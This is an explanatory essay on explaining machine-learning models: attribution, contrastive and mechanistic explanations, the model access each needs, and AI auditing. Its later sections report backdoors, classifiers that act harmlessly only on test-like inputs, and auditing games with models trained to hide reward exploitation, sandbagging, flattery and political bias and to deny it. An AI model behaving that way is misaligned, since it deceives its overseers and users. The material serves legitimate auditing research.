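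It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. As networks learned more logical functions at once, up to four, they had fewer explanations per function, so a model trained on many tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. But a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that language models contain several circuits that perform the "Mary" and "John" task equally well but hardly overlap. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a faithful circuit can mix distinct mechanisms that the model uses for different examples, and proposes grouping the examples by how the model processes them before looking for a circuit.

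Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. One is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity did not single one out, and a difference of one unit is a weak reason to reject a quite different explanation. Another is to require more of an explanation, such as accounting for all of the network's internal states and justifying whatever it leaves out. A third is that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation predicts the model's behaviour and lets people change it. That may be enough for correcting a fault, but finding out which algorithm a model uses requires the stricter tests, and several descriptions may still pass them.

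### What a partial mechanism explains

No one has a complete mechanistic explanation of a large language model's output, and all of the accounts above leave gaps. They can still answer narrower questions, as long as the answers don't depend on the missing parts.

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude ends the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected Claude to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the model predicted a different last word, but only if they intervened at the line break. This shows that the model chose the word at the line break on that prompt, though most of the computation remains unexplained.

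Negative conclusions need much more evidence than positive ones. To show that Claude never relied on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, a graph would have to account for every path to the output, including those that start at error nodes. One planned rhyme also doesn't show that the model generally plans its rhymes, since the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no features for the words it planned.

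## Which question each kind answers, and whether the kinds are distinct

People who receive a surprising output usually ask ordinary questions about it rather than asking for an attribution or a mechanism. Together, the three kinds of explanation answer these questions.

| Question | Kind of explanation | Answer for the scorer at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| What was this based on? | Input attribution | Mostly on x1 = 3 |
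| Why not the other result? | Contrastive | x1 was 3 rather than below 2 |
| What would have to change? | Contrastive, as a counterfactual | x1 would have to fall below 2 |
| How did the model work it out? | Mechanistic | Network A computed how far x1 exceeded x2, then added x2 |

The questions "Why not the other result?" and "What would have to change?" have almost the same answer here, but their answers can differ. Contrastive attribution scores explain why the model didn't give the other result, but they don't show how large a change would be enough to produce it.

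### What users ask

For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about what the users of their products want to know. They prepared nine categories of question, three of which concern the training data, the output and the model's performance. The other six are "how" (the model's overall logic), "why", "why not", "what if", "how to be that" (what would produce a different prediction) and "how to still be this" (what could change without altering the prediction). The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted these categories.

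The designers often ranked questions about individual predictions highest, and said that users asked them mainly after something unexpected happened. They also complained that the available tools answered "why" but not "why not". One designer described a sales tool in which LIME attributed a garment's poor prospects to its boot cut. She wanted to know, "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?", but couldn't tell from the attribution score.

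Liao and colleagues also matched the questions to methods, and their table mostly agrees with the one above. Scores for the features of one input answer "why", while contrastive and counterfactual methods can answer "why", "why not" and "how to be that". The tables differ on "how", which Liao and colleagues match to ranked features, decision trees and rules that approximate the whole model. None of these describes the model's internal steps. One designer would have answered "how" by saying only that the system matched keywords. Someone who asks how a model works may therefore want a rough description of its input-output function, in which case a circuit diagram would not help them.

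Only three of the users' questions were about "what if" or "how to be that". This may be because few of the products had features to answer such questions, though several designers saw uses for such features. The study is also limited because the designers spoke on behalf of users, all worked for one company, and were interviewed before chatbots based on large language models became widespread.

Users' reasons for asking also matter. One designer worked on a tool that predicted late deliveries, and its users asked "why" to find out what they could change. They could do nothing about the weather, but a smaller problem might need only a phone call. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends collecting users' questions first and then choosing a method.

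### Two other ways to sort the questions

In *Position*, Karimi (2026) sorts explanations by whether they concern the data ("what?"), the model ("how?") or a decision ("why (not)?"). Counterfactuals go under "why (not)", while LIME, SHAP and mechanistic work all go under "how" because they describe how a model turns inputs into outputs. The scheme therefore separates counterfactuals from attribution, but not attribution from mechanistic explanation. LIME and SHAP would fit equally well under "why", since one of Karimi's "why" questions is why the model made a specific decision for a given input.

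*MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses language models to classify a user's question, choose an explanation method and write up the result. The paper defines a contrastive explanation as one that answers "Why this output instead of that output", and a counterfactual explanation as one that describes what different inputs would have led to. However, the system produces its contrastive explanations with SHAP, an attribution method.

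This is defensible in the test case, where the model predicts only whether a patient has diabetes. Anything that raises the probability of diabetes lowers the probability of no diabetes by the same amount, so a score for one output is also a score for the contrast between the two. It would not work with three possible diagnoses, because a symptom could raise the probability of two diseases equally. The symptom would then get a high score for the predicted disease without explaining why the model chose that disease over the other.

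One of their example questions is why a woman aged 60 with a body mass index of 28 has a higher chance of diabetes. This compares her with other people rather than one output with another. SHAP can address this question if its baseline represents the people the user has in mind.

### From "M54" to "motorway"

Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate MExGen with a text that mentions the M54, a road in England. The summary of this text replaces "M54" with "motorway" and copies the phrase "further skeletal remains". They say the example shows that their method captures abstract links as well as copied words.

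MExGen scores each part of a text by its effect on the whole summary. A high score for "M54" therefore shows only that the summary as a whole depended on "M54", not that the word "motorway" did. Readers connect the two because they know that the M54 is a motorway. To test the connection, we could score each part of the text by its effect on the probability of "motorway".

A contrastive explanation of "motorway" depends on the foil, the word it is compared with. Monteiro Paes and colleagues don't specify a foil, so the ones here are hypothetical. If the foil is "railway", the explanation is probably that the text contains "M54", which names a road. If the foil is "M54", the question is why the model didn't copy the name. Suppose that "motorway" and "M54" are single tokens with logits of 6 and 5, and that removing the name from the text lowers them to 2 and 1. The name then has a contrastive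 score of (6 − 2) − (5 − 1) = 0, although it raised both logits by 4. The model may have chosen "motorway" because the summaries in its training data used general terms more often than road numbers, in which case nothing in this text explains the choice.

A counterfactual could answer what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In a hypothetical example, if replacing "M54" with "A54" made the model write "road" instead, the first letter of the name would have made the difference.

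The attribution doesn't show how the model got from the road's name to its type. The model may have learned that British road names beginning with M belong to motorways, or it may have memorised a link between this name and the word "motorway". Testing it on a road number that doesn't exist might show whether it treats unfamiliar names in the same way, but not which internal steps it takes. In a mechanistic study, researchers could patch in activations from a run on "A54" and look for where the model represents the type of road. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did no such study, and they acknowledge that their explanations do not fully characterise how models make predictions.

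### Two dimensions instead of three kinds

"Input" and "mechanistic" describe what an explanation is made of, while "contrastive" describes the question it answers. Input and mechanistic explanations can therefore each be contrastive or non-contrastive, and methods exist for all four combinations.

| | Why this output? | Why this output rather than that one? |
|---|---|---|
| **Parts of the input** | MExGen scores the sentences behind a summary | Contrastive erasure scores the words that favour "barking" over "crying" |
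| **Parts of the model** | An attribution graph traces the features that promote "Austin" | Path patching finds the heads that put "Mary" ahead of "John" |

*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) proposes a similar structure. Räz divides machine learning into the system in the world, the data, the input-output function, the model that computes it and the procedure that trains the model. An "interpretability type" is defined by which of these parts we want to explain and which we use to explain them. For example, we can use the trained model to explain one output, or use the model and its training together to explain the whole function. Räz uses contrast to draw finer distinctions within a type.

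Activation patching combines the two dimensions by giving a contrastive explanation in terms of a model's internal parts. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which researchers run the model on a clean input, on a corrupted input, and on the corrupted input again with one activation restored to its clean value. Suppose the scorer accepts the clean input (3, 1) with a score of 3 and rejects the corrupted input (1, 1) with a score of 1. Restoring the activation of the unit that computes ReLU(x1 − x2) to its clean value of 2 brings the score back to 3 in Network A, but only to 2 in Network B. The unit therefore accounts for the whole difference between the two scores in Network A and half of it in Network B.

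*ICX360*'s division of explanations into three kinds is useful for choosing software, but the three kinds are not all distinct. An explanation can use parts of the input or parts of the model, and either sort can have a foil.

### Must there be a contrast?

If every explanation is contrastive, as Räz takes Miller to suggest, the left-hand column of the table should be empty. This view has some support. Most attribution methods need a baseline, so an attribution with no stated foil may have an unstated one. For example, the Shapley values of 2.5 and 0.5 explain why the score was 3 rather than 0.

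Räz thinks that contrasts are useful but not always necessary. If a rejected applicant asks why they got their prediction and the function is simple, a complete description of the function can answer them. For instance, if a scorer returns the larger of two numbers and accepts when the result is at least 2, describing that rule explains why it accepted (3, 1) without naming an alternative. An applicant might also ask which data about them the model used. Räz counts the answer as a partial explanation because the input partly determines the output. The answer could also reveal that the bank had the wrong income on file.

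Someone who agrees with Miller could reply that a complete description satisfies people because it answers every possible contrastive question at once. Räz himself notes that full knowledge of a function implies the answers to all counterfactual questions about it. The dispute is then partly about whether an explanation that covers every contrast counts as contrastive, a question with little practical consequence.

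Räz's other argument, that a contrast rules out some answers, matters more. A counterfactual such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned £45,000" treats the model as fixed and is about what the applicant should change. The applicant may instead want to know why the bank used this model rather than one that would have approved them. Räz recommends contrasts between models and between datasets as well as between inputs, and thinks an open question is sometimes better because it allows for all of these.

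### Shared techniques

Zhang and colleagues argue that much of the field is a single subject. They compare three types of attribution, which score input features, training examples or components of the model such as neurons and attention heads. Different communities developed these methods, often under different names, but the techniques are largely the same.

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Model components |
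|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove parts directly | Leave-one-out | Remove an example and retrain | Activation patching |
| Average over combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients | Gradient times input | GradDot | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear formula | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Attribution patching is a good example. Patching every activation separately takes one run for each, so researchers estimate the effects as

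effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂F/∂a

Here a is an activation, F is the number that measures the behaviour, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every activation in the model. The formula is gradient times input, with activations in place of inputs and the corrupted run as the starting point, so it should share that method's weakness on curved functions.

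Zhang and colleagues hope that each community will borrow from the others. Second-order gradients, for instance, are common in work on training data but, by their account, had not been used in work on components. They also answer the objection that the three areas have separate aims and have done well independently, arguing that unification need not erase the differences.

Explanations that use the same formula still aren't interchangeable, because scores for inputs describe the function a model computes, while scores for components describe how the model implements it. Leave-one-out gives x1 a score of 2 at (3, 1) in both networks, but the same subtraction applied to the hidden unit gives 2 in Network A and 1 in Network B. Zhang and colleagues accept something close to this when they write that the three types give complementary information and that component methods are inherently specific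 to a model.

Their comparison also covers only part of mechanistic explanation. A list of scored components shows which ones mattered, but not what they do or how they are connected. COAR, for example, predicts the effect of ablating several components by adding their individual scores, which leaves out the relationships between them. In the study of "Mary" and "John", after finding the important heads, the researchers still had to work out what those heads did and how they were connected.

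### One kind of explanation or several?

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, argues that "explanation" covers at least four things, each with its own standard of success:

- Diagnostic explanations expose a model's inner mechanisms.
- Explication explanations make an output understandable to someone.
- Expectation explanations give stable generalisations about how a model behaves.
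- Role explanations justify the use of a model in its social setting.

Yao starts from the idea that a cause is something we could manipulate to change an effect. Different requests for explanation concern different changes, so they need different causes. Someone who asks why a model classified an image as it did may want to know which features to alter, or how a different mix of labels in the dataset would have changed the model. A full answer to one question would not answer the other. We also cannot always replace a general explanation with a more detailed one. The movement of electrons in a processor produces everything a program does, but describing that movement would explain the program poorly.

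Karimi, by contrast, tries to unify the kinds of explanation by arguing that every question about a model is a causal question, and that the true causal model of the relevant system is both necessary and sufficient for answering it. His proof of sufficiency adds less than it seems to, because he defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model. He also describes mechanistic interpretability as successful, exact causal discovery. That description fits the full list of a network's operations, but the simplified descriptions people can read are not exact. Méloux and colleagues found many different ones that passed the same tests.

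The two positions partly agree, since Yao also thinks that explanations should reveal causes and Karimi also distinguishes several types of question. Causality can provide a common standard of correctness without settling which causes a person needs to know about. The kinds in *ICX360* are distinct in this practical sense, because a perfect answer to one question can leave another unanswered.

Pluralism also has a drawback, because almost anything could count as an explanation if every request creates its own kind. In response, Räz hopes for a limited list of reasonable requests, with a limited set of acceptable answers to each, though he admits that nobody has drawn one up. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, takes a step in this direction by classifying explanations according to level of organisation, mode of analysis, period covered and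 how far they generalise.

Yao adds that we can judge separately whether an explanation is true to the facts and whether it helps someone understand. The MExGen user study, for example, could not show whether the explanations were true to the facts.

### Taking one kind for another

The designer with the sales tool needed a counterfactual but had an attribution. If she had read "boot cut" as advice to change the cut, she might have ordered skinny trousers that would sell no better. An attribution's baseline may differ from the alternative the user has in mind.

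In the "M54" example, a reader could make the opposite mistake and read a mechanism into the attribution. Seeing the name highlighted, they may conclude that the model has learned how British roads are named and trust it with roads that were not in its training data. But the attribution score would be just as high if the model had memorised this one road.

Evidence from inside a model can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attribution to inputs may show no reliance on sensitive features while a study of components finds neurons that encode biased patterns. That finding would be a good reason to investigate further, but it alone would not show that the bias affected any particular output, because a model can represent information it doesn't use. To test this, researchers would have to change the activations of those neurons and see whether the output changed.

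Counterfactuals about a model are also easy to confuse with predictions about the world. Suppose a bank's model would approve an applicant who earned £5,000 more. The applicant finds a better-paid job and applies again, but the new application also shows that they have been with their employer for only a month, and the model rejects them. The counterfactual was correct, because it described a change in income alone. To advise the applicant, we would also need to know how changing one fact about a person affects the other facts, and this is the best argument for Karimi's insistence on causal models.

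### What the law asks for

Legal rules oblige people to answer some of these questions. Yao draws three requirements from earlier work on explanation in law: an explanation should identify the factors that contributed to an output, pick out those that someone can act on, and take account of the setting in which people use the system. An attribution could identify the contributing factors, while a counterfactual is better suited to showing what someone can act on. Neither covers the setting, which is also outside any mechanism in the model.

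In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just tell them that their credit score was too low. The required explanation is mainly an attribution. Under the official commentary, the lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, so it doesn't have to tell the applicant what would have changed the decision.

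The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a refusal based on a scoring system. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of people who only just passed or of all applicants. Both methods are attributions, and the choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 5 for length of employment. If people who just passed average 14 and 20, the gaps are 4 and 15, so the main reason is length of employment. If all applicants average 30 and 18, the gaps are 20 and 13, so the main reason is income. The comparison with people who just passed comes closer to answering why the lender refused this applicant rather than accepting them.

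European law puts more weight on the procedure. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions, and scholars have long debated what kind of explanation this requires. The EU Court of Justice addressed the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had rejected a customer after an automated credit assessment, and the Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result.

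The Court ruled out the most literal kind of mechanistic explanation. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. She would get the same counterfactuals from networks A and B, so such an explanation could satisfy the Court without showing which network had assessed her.

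## What each level of access makes possible

The customer in the Court's case could have found such counterfactuals herself if the company had let her submit altered data and see the results. Other explanations need more access. Wei and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to a language model. They count text only and output probabilities as black-box access, and gradients and attention scores as white-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, instead treat output probabilities as "grey-box" access, as do Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

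The four levels of access suit a toolkit that explains outputs in terms of inputs. Mechanistic work needs finer distinctions, because someone may be able to read a model's activations but not change them, or to do both without seeing the weights.

### Text and output probabilities

A person who can see only a model's text output can change the prompt and read the new response, which is enough to run CELL, or MExGen with a text-only scalarizer. When the model is a classifier or a scorer, leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP also need only its inputs and outputs, because each output is already a label or a number.

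Access also varies in how freely a person can change the prompt. A chat application wraps each message in a template that marks who is speaking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses three techniques that work around the template. Prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's response and lets the model continue. User persona sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion drops the template and has the model continue raw text. All three count as black-box techniques because they return only text, but they don't work on a service that accepts only ordinary chat messages.

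Output probabilities let MExGen calculate how likely the model is to write its original response when the prompt is changed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume access to the logits of the whole vocabulary at every position, so a service that reports only the few most likely tokens may not be enough. For example, if a summary contained "motorway" and removing "M54" from the article pushed "motorway" out of the reported list, its new probability would be unknown. Contrastive erasure also needs the probability of the foil, which may never have been among the most likely tokens.

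### Gradients and attention scores

One backward pass through a model gives the gradient with respect to every input. Someone without this access can estimate it from queries, as Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, notes, by moving each input slightly in both directions:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x with xᵢ + h) − f(x with xᵢ − h)] / 2h

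For the scorer at (3, 1) with h = 0.1, this gives (3.1 − 2.9)/0.2 = 1 for x1 and (3 − 3)/0.2 = 0 for x2. Both values are correct, and computing them takes four queries. An image of 28 by 28 pixels would take 1,568 queries, and a search that follows the gradient needs a new estimate at each step. The method doesn't work on a language model that accepts only text, because words can't change by small amounts.

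Gradients don't guarantee a better search, however. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 methods for finding counterfactuals. Six need gradients, one needs the coefficients of a linear model, and four work with any model. One of the four, Growing Spheres, tries random points in a widening region around the input until the model gives the desired class. On a neural network that predicted people's incomes, it always succeeded, in about 0.01 seconds. The gradient method of Wachter and colleagues succeeded half the time and took almost 16 seconds. But Growing Spheres made an average of 3.8 redundant changes, compared with 0.5 for DICE, which uses gradients. Other gradient methods did no better than Growing Spheres on this measure. Random search is much easier with a short list of features than with a document.

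Access to attention scores is separate from access to gradients, since a person could have either without the other. Attention scores show how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions. None of the methods in *ICX360* uses them, and they are hard to interpret alone. For example, in the GPT-2 circuit that chooses between "Mary" and "John", they show which positions the name movers and negative name movers attend to, but not that the two have opposite effects.

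### Activations and weights

Several methods read a model's activations without changing them. The logit lens applies the model's final step to an activation from an earlier layer to show which words that activation already makes likely. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits activations into features that people can label. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in ordinary language.

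Reading activations can also help with the other kinds of explanation. Grad-CAM, one of the image methods that AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, describe, is an input attribution method that uses both activations and gradients. A late layer of an image classifier contains several feature maps, each of which records how strongly some pattern is present in each region. Grad-CAM computes

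map = ReLU(Σ αₖ · Aₖ)

where Aₖ is feature map k, and αₖ is the average gradient of the class's logit with respect to that map. Suppose an image has two regions, the maps are (4, 0) and (1, 3), and their weights are 0.5 and −1. The sum is (1, −3), so Grad-CAM highlights only the first region. Contrast-CAM makes this contrastive by taking the gradient of a loss that compares the predicted class with another one. In an illustration by AlRegib and Prabhushankar, the question "Why spoonbill?" highlights the bird's head and body, while "Why spoonbill rather than flamingo?" highlights its neck.

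Ablation, activation patching and steering all require permission to change activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs. Sheshadri and colleagues make a steering vector for honesty by subtracting the activations for dishonest responses from those for honest ones. A researcher who can only read activations can find a representation of a user's political views, but can't remove it to see whether the model's answer changes.

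With access to the weights, researchers can work out how a model's parts are connected, as in an attribution graph, and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further. They can do this without their own copy if they have what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, which lets outsiders run any analysis on the developer's computers but not copy the weights. Hidden weights can sometimes be calculated from other information. If a service reports that an activation of 2 contributes 1 to the next unit, the weight between them must be 0.5. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose a significant risk.

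The table lists the minimum access for methods applied to neural networks.

| Access | What it adds | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Text or label only | Change the input and see the output | MExGen with a text scalarizer, CELL, Growing Spheres |
| Output probabilities | See how likely any given response is | MExGen with log probabilities, contrastive erasure by deletion |
| Gradients | Measure sensitivity to every input at once | Gradient times input, integrated gradients, Token Highlighter, the search of Wachter and colleagues |
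| Attention scores | See where each position draws information from | Attribution by attention |
| Readable activations | See intermediate results | Logit lens, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles; with gradients, Grad-CAM and Contrast-CAM |
| Changeable activations | Test what an internal part does | Ablation, activation patching, steering |
| Usable weights | Trace connections and retrain | Attribution graphs, fine-tuning |

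### The cost of working from outputs

Every altered prompt costs another run of the model. For a document of 20 sentences, with whole sentences as the parts, the numbers are:

| Method | Altered prompts |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 20 |
| CELL with a budget of 50 | up to 50 |
| L-SHAP with two neighbours on either side | 158 |
| C-LIME with 10 prompts per sentence | 200 |
| m-CELL | up to 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 |
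| Exact Shapley values | 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 |

At two seconds a run, leave-one-out would take 40 seconds and exact Shapley values would take 24 days. CELL stops when its computation budget runs out and returns the best prompt it has found, even if the response to that prompt doesn't pass the threshold.

Random variation increases the number of runs needed. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses, and a change in the response after deleting a sentence may be due to chance. Suppose the similarity between a new response and the original has a standard deviation of 0.1 when the prompt stays the same. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, which would hide an effect of 0.05. Averaging 50 runs of each version reduces that standard deviation to 0.02, but leave-one-out on a 20-sentence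 prompt then takes 50 runs of each of 21 versions, or 1,050 in total.

Making the system always pick the likeliest token avoids this problem, but the explanation then describes a response that may differ from the ones users see. Output probabilities offer a better solution because the model can score the same response every time, without sampling. Scoring is also faster, since a model can score a 60-token response in one pass but needs 60 steps to write one. With text alone, the result also depends on a scalarizer, and two reasonable similarity measures can rank the sentences differently.

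### Documents and training data

No level of access to a model includes a record of how it was developed. If a model uses "motorway" in a summary because the summaries in its training data tended to use general terms, an auditor would need that data to show this. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to training data, documents, source code and the developer's own test results. Such access can be useful even without access to the model. For example, audits of widely used training datasets have found hateful and abusive material.

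Cen and Alur divide this access further, separating the training data, the training procedure and the "model skeleton", which shows how the parts of a system fit together but leaves out the weights. The training procedure can reveal decisions like Facebook's, in about 2017, to give emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the ranking objective could have questioned it before anyone measured the harm.

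None of these materials is enough to explain a particular output. The same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently, for example because their initial weights differ, and the same skeleton can have many different sets of weights. Cen and Alur therefore argue that an auditor must have some access to the trained model itself.

Some methods that seem to need only queries also need data. Four of the methods in *CARLA* work with any model, and two of these are versions of FACE, which returns a real case from the dataset as its counterfactual. A bank's customers could not run either version if they could query its model freely but had no access to its data.

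### Who has which access

Users of a commercial service have only what its programming interface returns, and many research tools require more. Wei and colleagues compared their toolkit with six others that can explain language models. Of the six, only SHAP also worked through such an interface, while Inseq, Captum, ContextCite, TextGenSHAP and GiLOT did not. Captum, for instance, computes log probabilities, so it can't handle a model that returns only text.

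Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, allow every method in the table. Sheshadri and colleagues worked with one of these models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, so they could retrain it, steer it and apply sparse autoencoders that another company, Goodfire, had already published for it. But the download doesn't include the training data or the developer's records.

An open model can be studied in place of a closed one. Casper and colleagues report that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from applying white-box methods to open models and reusing the results. Freiesleben doubts that substitution suits explanation, because an explanation has to be faithful to the model in question. An attacker needs only one input that works, and can check it with one query to the closed model. One query can also check whether a counterfactual found on a substitute works on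 the closed model, but not whether a smaller change would have been enough. A mechanism found in a substitute can't be checked on the closed model at all.

Outside evaluators can have more access than customers only if developers or the law allow it. As of January 2024, according to Casper and colleagues, the publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary systems had involved black-box access and limited documents, such as short summaries of a model. They describe several ways to give auditors more access without leaking the weights. Auditors could work at the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or send analyses through a special interface. They could also develop tests on a mock model and mock data, then have the developer run those tests on the real model and data. Contracts and legal duties of confidentiality, which financial auditors already accept, would cover the remaining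 risk.

### How much access does an audit need?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. They can therefore miss rare failures, particularly backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only after a specific trigger. Queries alone can also miss abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. Fine-tuning can expose these, since a small number of harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training. Even when queries reveal a fault, they provide little information about how to fix it.

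Their strongest claim is that queries can show that failures exist, while understanding the internals can provide evidence that they don't. They give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence of neutrality than any number of balanced answers. This is right in principle but would seldom help in practice. A capable language model given the text "I am a conservative" will almost certainly represent the user's politics in its activations, whether or not it panders. The auditor would then have to find out how the model uses that information, which is a much harder mechanistic problem.

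Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. Queries provide direct evidence about the system that people will use, whereas training data and documents only suggest how it might behave. The same test works on systems with different designs, so regulators can standardise it and repeat it cheaply. Developers also don't have to reveal trade secrets. Queries can cover situations that haven't occurred yet. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, normally using records of past candidates. When there are too few records, the auditor has to invent test cases and needs at least query access to run them.

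Testing a system's responses to inputs may not show how it would behave in practice. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that behaved harmlessly on inputs that looked like tests and discriminated on the rest. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault.

Cen and Alur accept, as Casper and colleagues do, that black-box access isn't always sufficient, since it doesn't reveal a developer's intentions or whether they followed good practice. The two papers differ mainly on how much more access auditors need. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny, while Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, because audits that must cover many systems can't be tailored to each one.

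Cen and Alur work out what else an auditor needs by treating an audit as a statistical test with a presumption that one side has to overturn. Suppose the presumption is that a system fails too often, and the developer has to show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in n random queries would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 2,995 queries. The same test takes about three million queries for a rate of one in a million. A few thousand queries can therefore rule out moderate failure rates, as long as the test inputs resemble the real ones. The case for access to the internals is much stronger when failures are very rare or someone has deliberately hidden them.

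### Experiments with different access

A few experiments, called auditing games, have tested what investigators can find with different tools. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues describe two such games. In one, run by Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward. In the other, Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability.

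People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* uses an AI agent as the investigator, so researchers can repeat the same test with different tools. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or criticising proposals to regulate AI. They instilled each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

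The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. It investigated each target 16 times with each tool.

| Additional tool | Access it uses | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Text | 35.5 |
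| Text completion, scaffolded | Text | 58.0 |
| User persona sampling, scaffolded | Text | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | Text | 51.6 |
| The same three, unscaffolded | Text | 34.5–35.0 |
| Steering towards honesty | Changeable activations | 22.3 |

"Scaffolded" means that another language model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them on the target and gave the agent the results. The same techniques were useless when the agent had to write its own prompts. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never used it.

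White-box tools helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for models trained on conversations. Models trained on conversations with the stronger training were hard to audit with any tool. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

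Results for individual behaviours were more mixed. In models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the agent found the hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with scaffolded prefilling. No white-box tool helped the agent find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, but scaffolded user persona sampling revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. When asked to write the user's side of the conversation, the target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

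Access to internals may still be useful despite these results. An investigator can ignore an additional tool, so when adding one lowers success, the agent must have used it badly. For instance, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions. With a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A more capable investigator might have followed up on those features, and much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 now exist.

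The comparison may also favour particular tools. Text completion suits models that learned their behaviour from documents, and most of its advantage came from those models. But narrow fine-tuning tends to leave traces in the activations that are easy to read, so white-box tools might do even worse on behaviours that emerged in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that an agent could use such traces to identify the subject of the training data much more accurately than agents that could only send prompts. The agent compared activations from before and after fine-tuning, so it also needed the earlier version of the model, which a customer or auditor may not have.

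The task in *AuditBench* also suits black-box tools. A hidden behaviour is a pattern in a model's input-output function, so the right prompts can reveal it. The agent had to say what the model did, which it could do without knowing any of the internal steps that produced the behaviour.

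## Why queries are enough for two kinds and not for the third

Wei and colleagues don't argue for their claim that queries are enough for input attribution and contrastive explanation but not for mechanistic explanation. The difference between a function and its implementation supplies an argument:

1. A model's input-output function fixes every perturbation score, and it determines which changed prompts count as contrastive prompts.
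2. Each query reveals that function at one point.
3. Queries can therefore produce perturbation scores and contrastive prompts.
4. A mechanistic explanation concerns the implementation.
5. Two implementations can agree on every input.
6. Queries alone therefore cannot show which mechanistic explanation is correct.

### A proof with networks A and B

Suppose an investigator can send the scorer as many inputs as they like, and must then judge the claim "no hidden unit is active on (1, 3)". The claim is true of Network A, whose only hidden unit has the value 0 on that input, and false of Network B, where h2 has the value 2.

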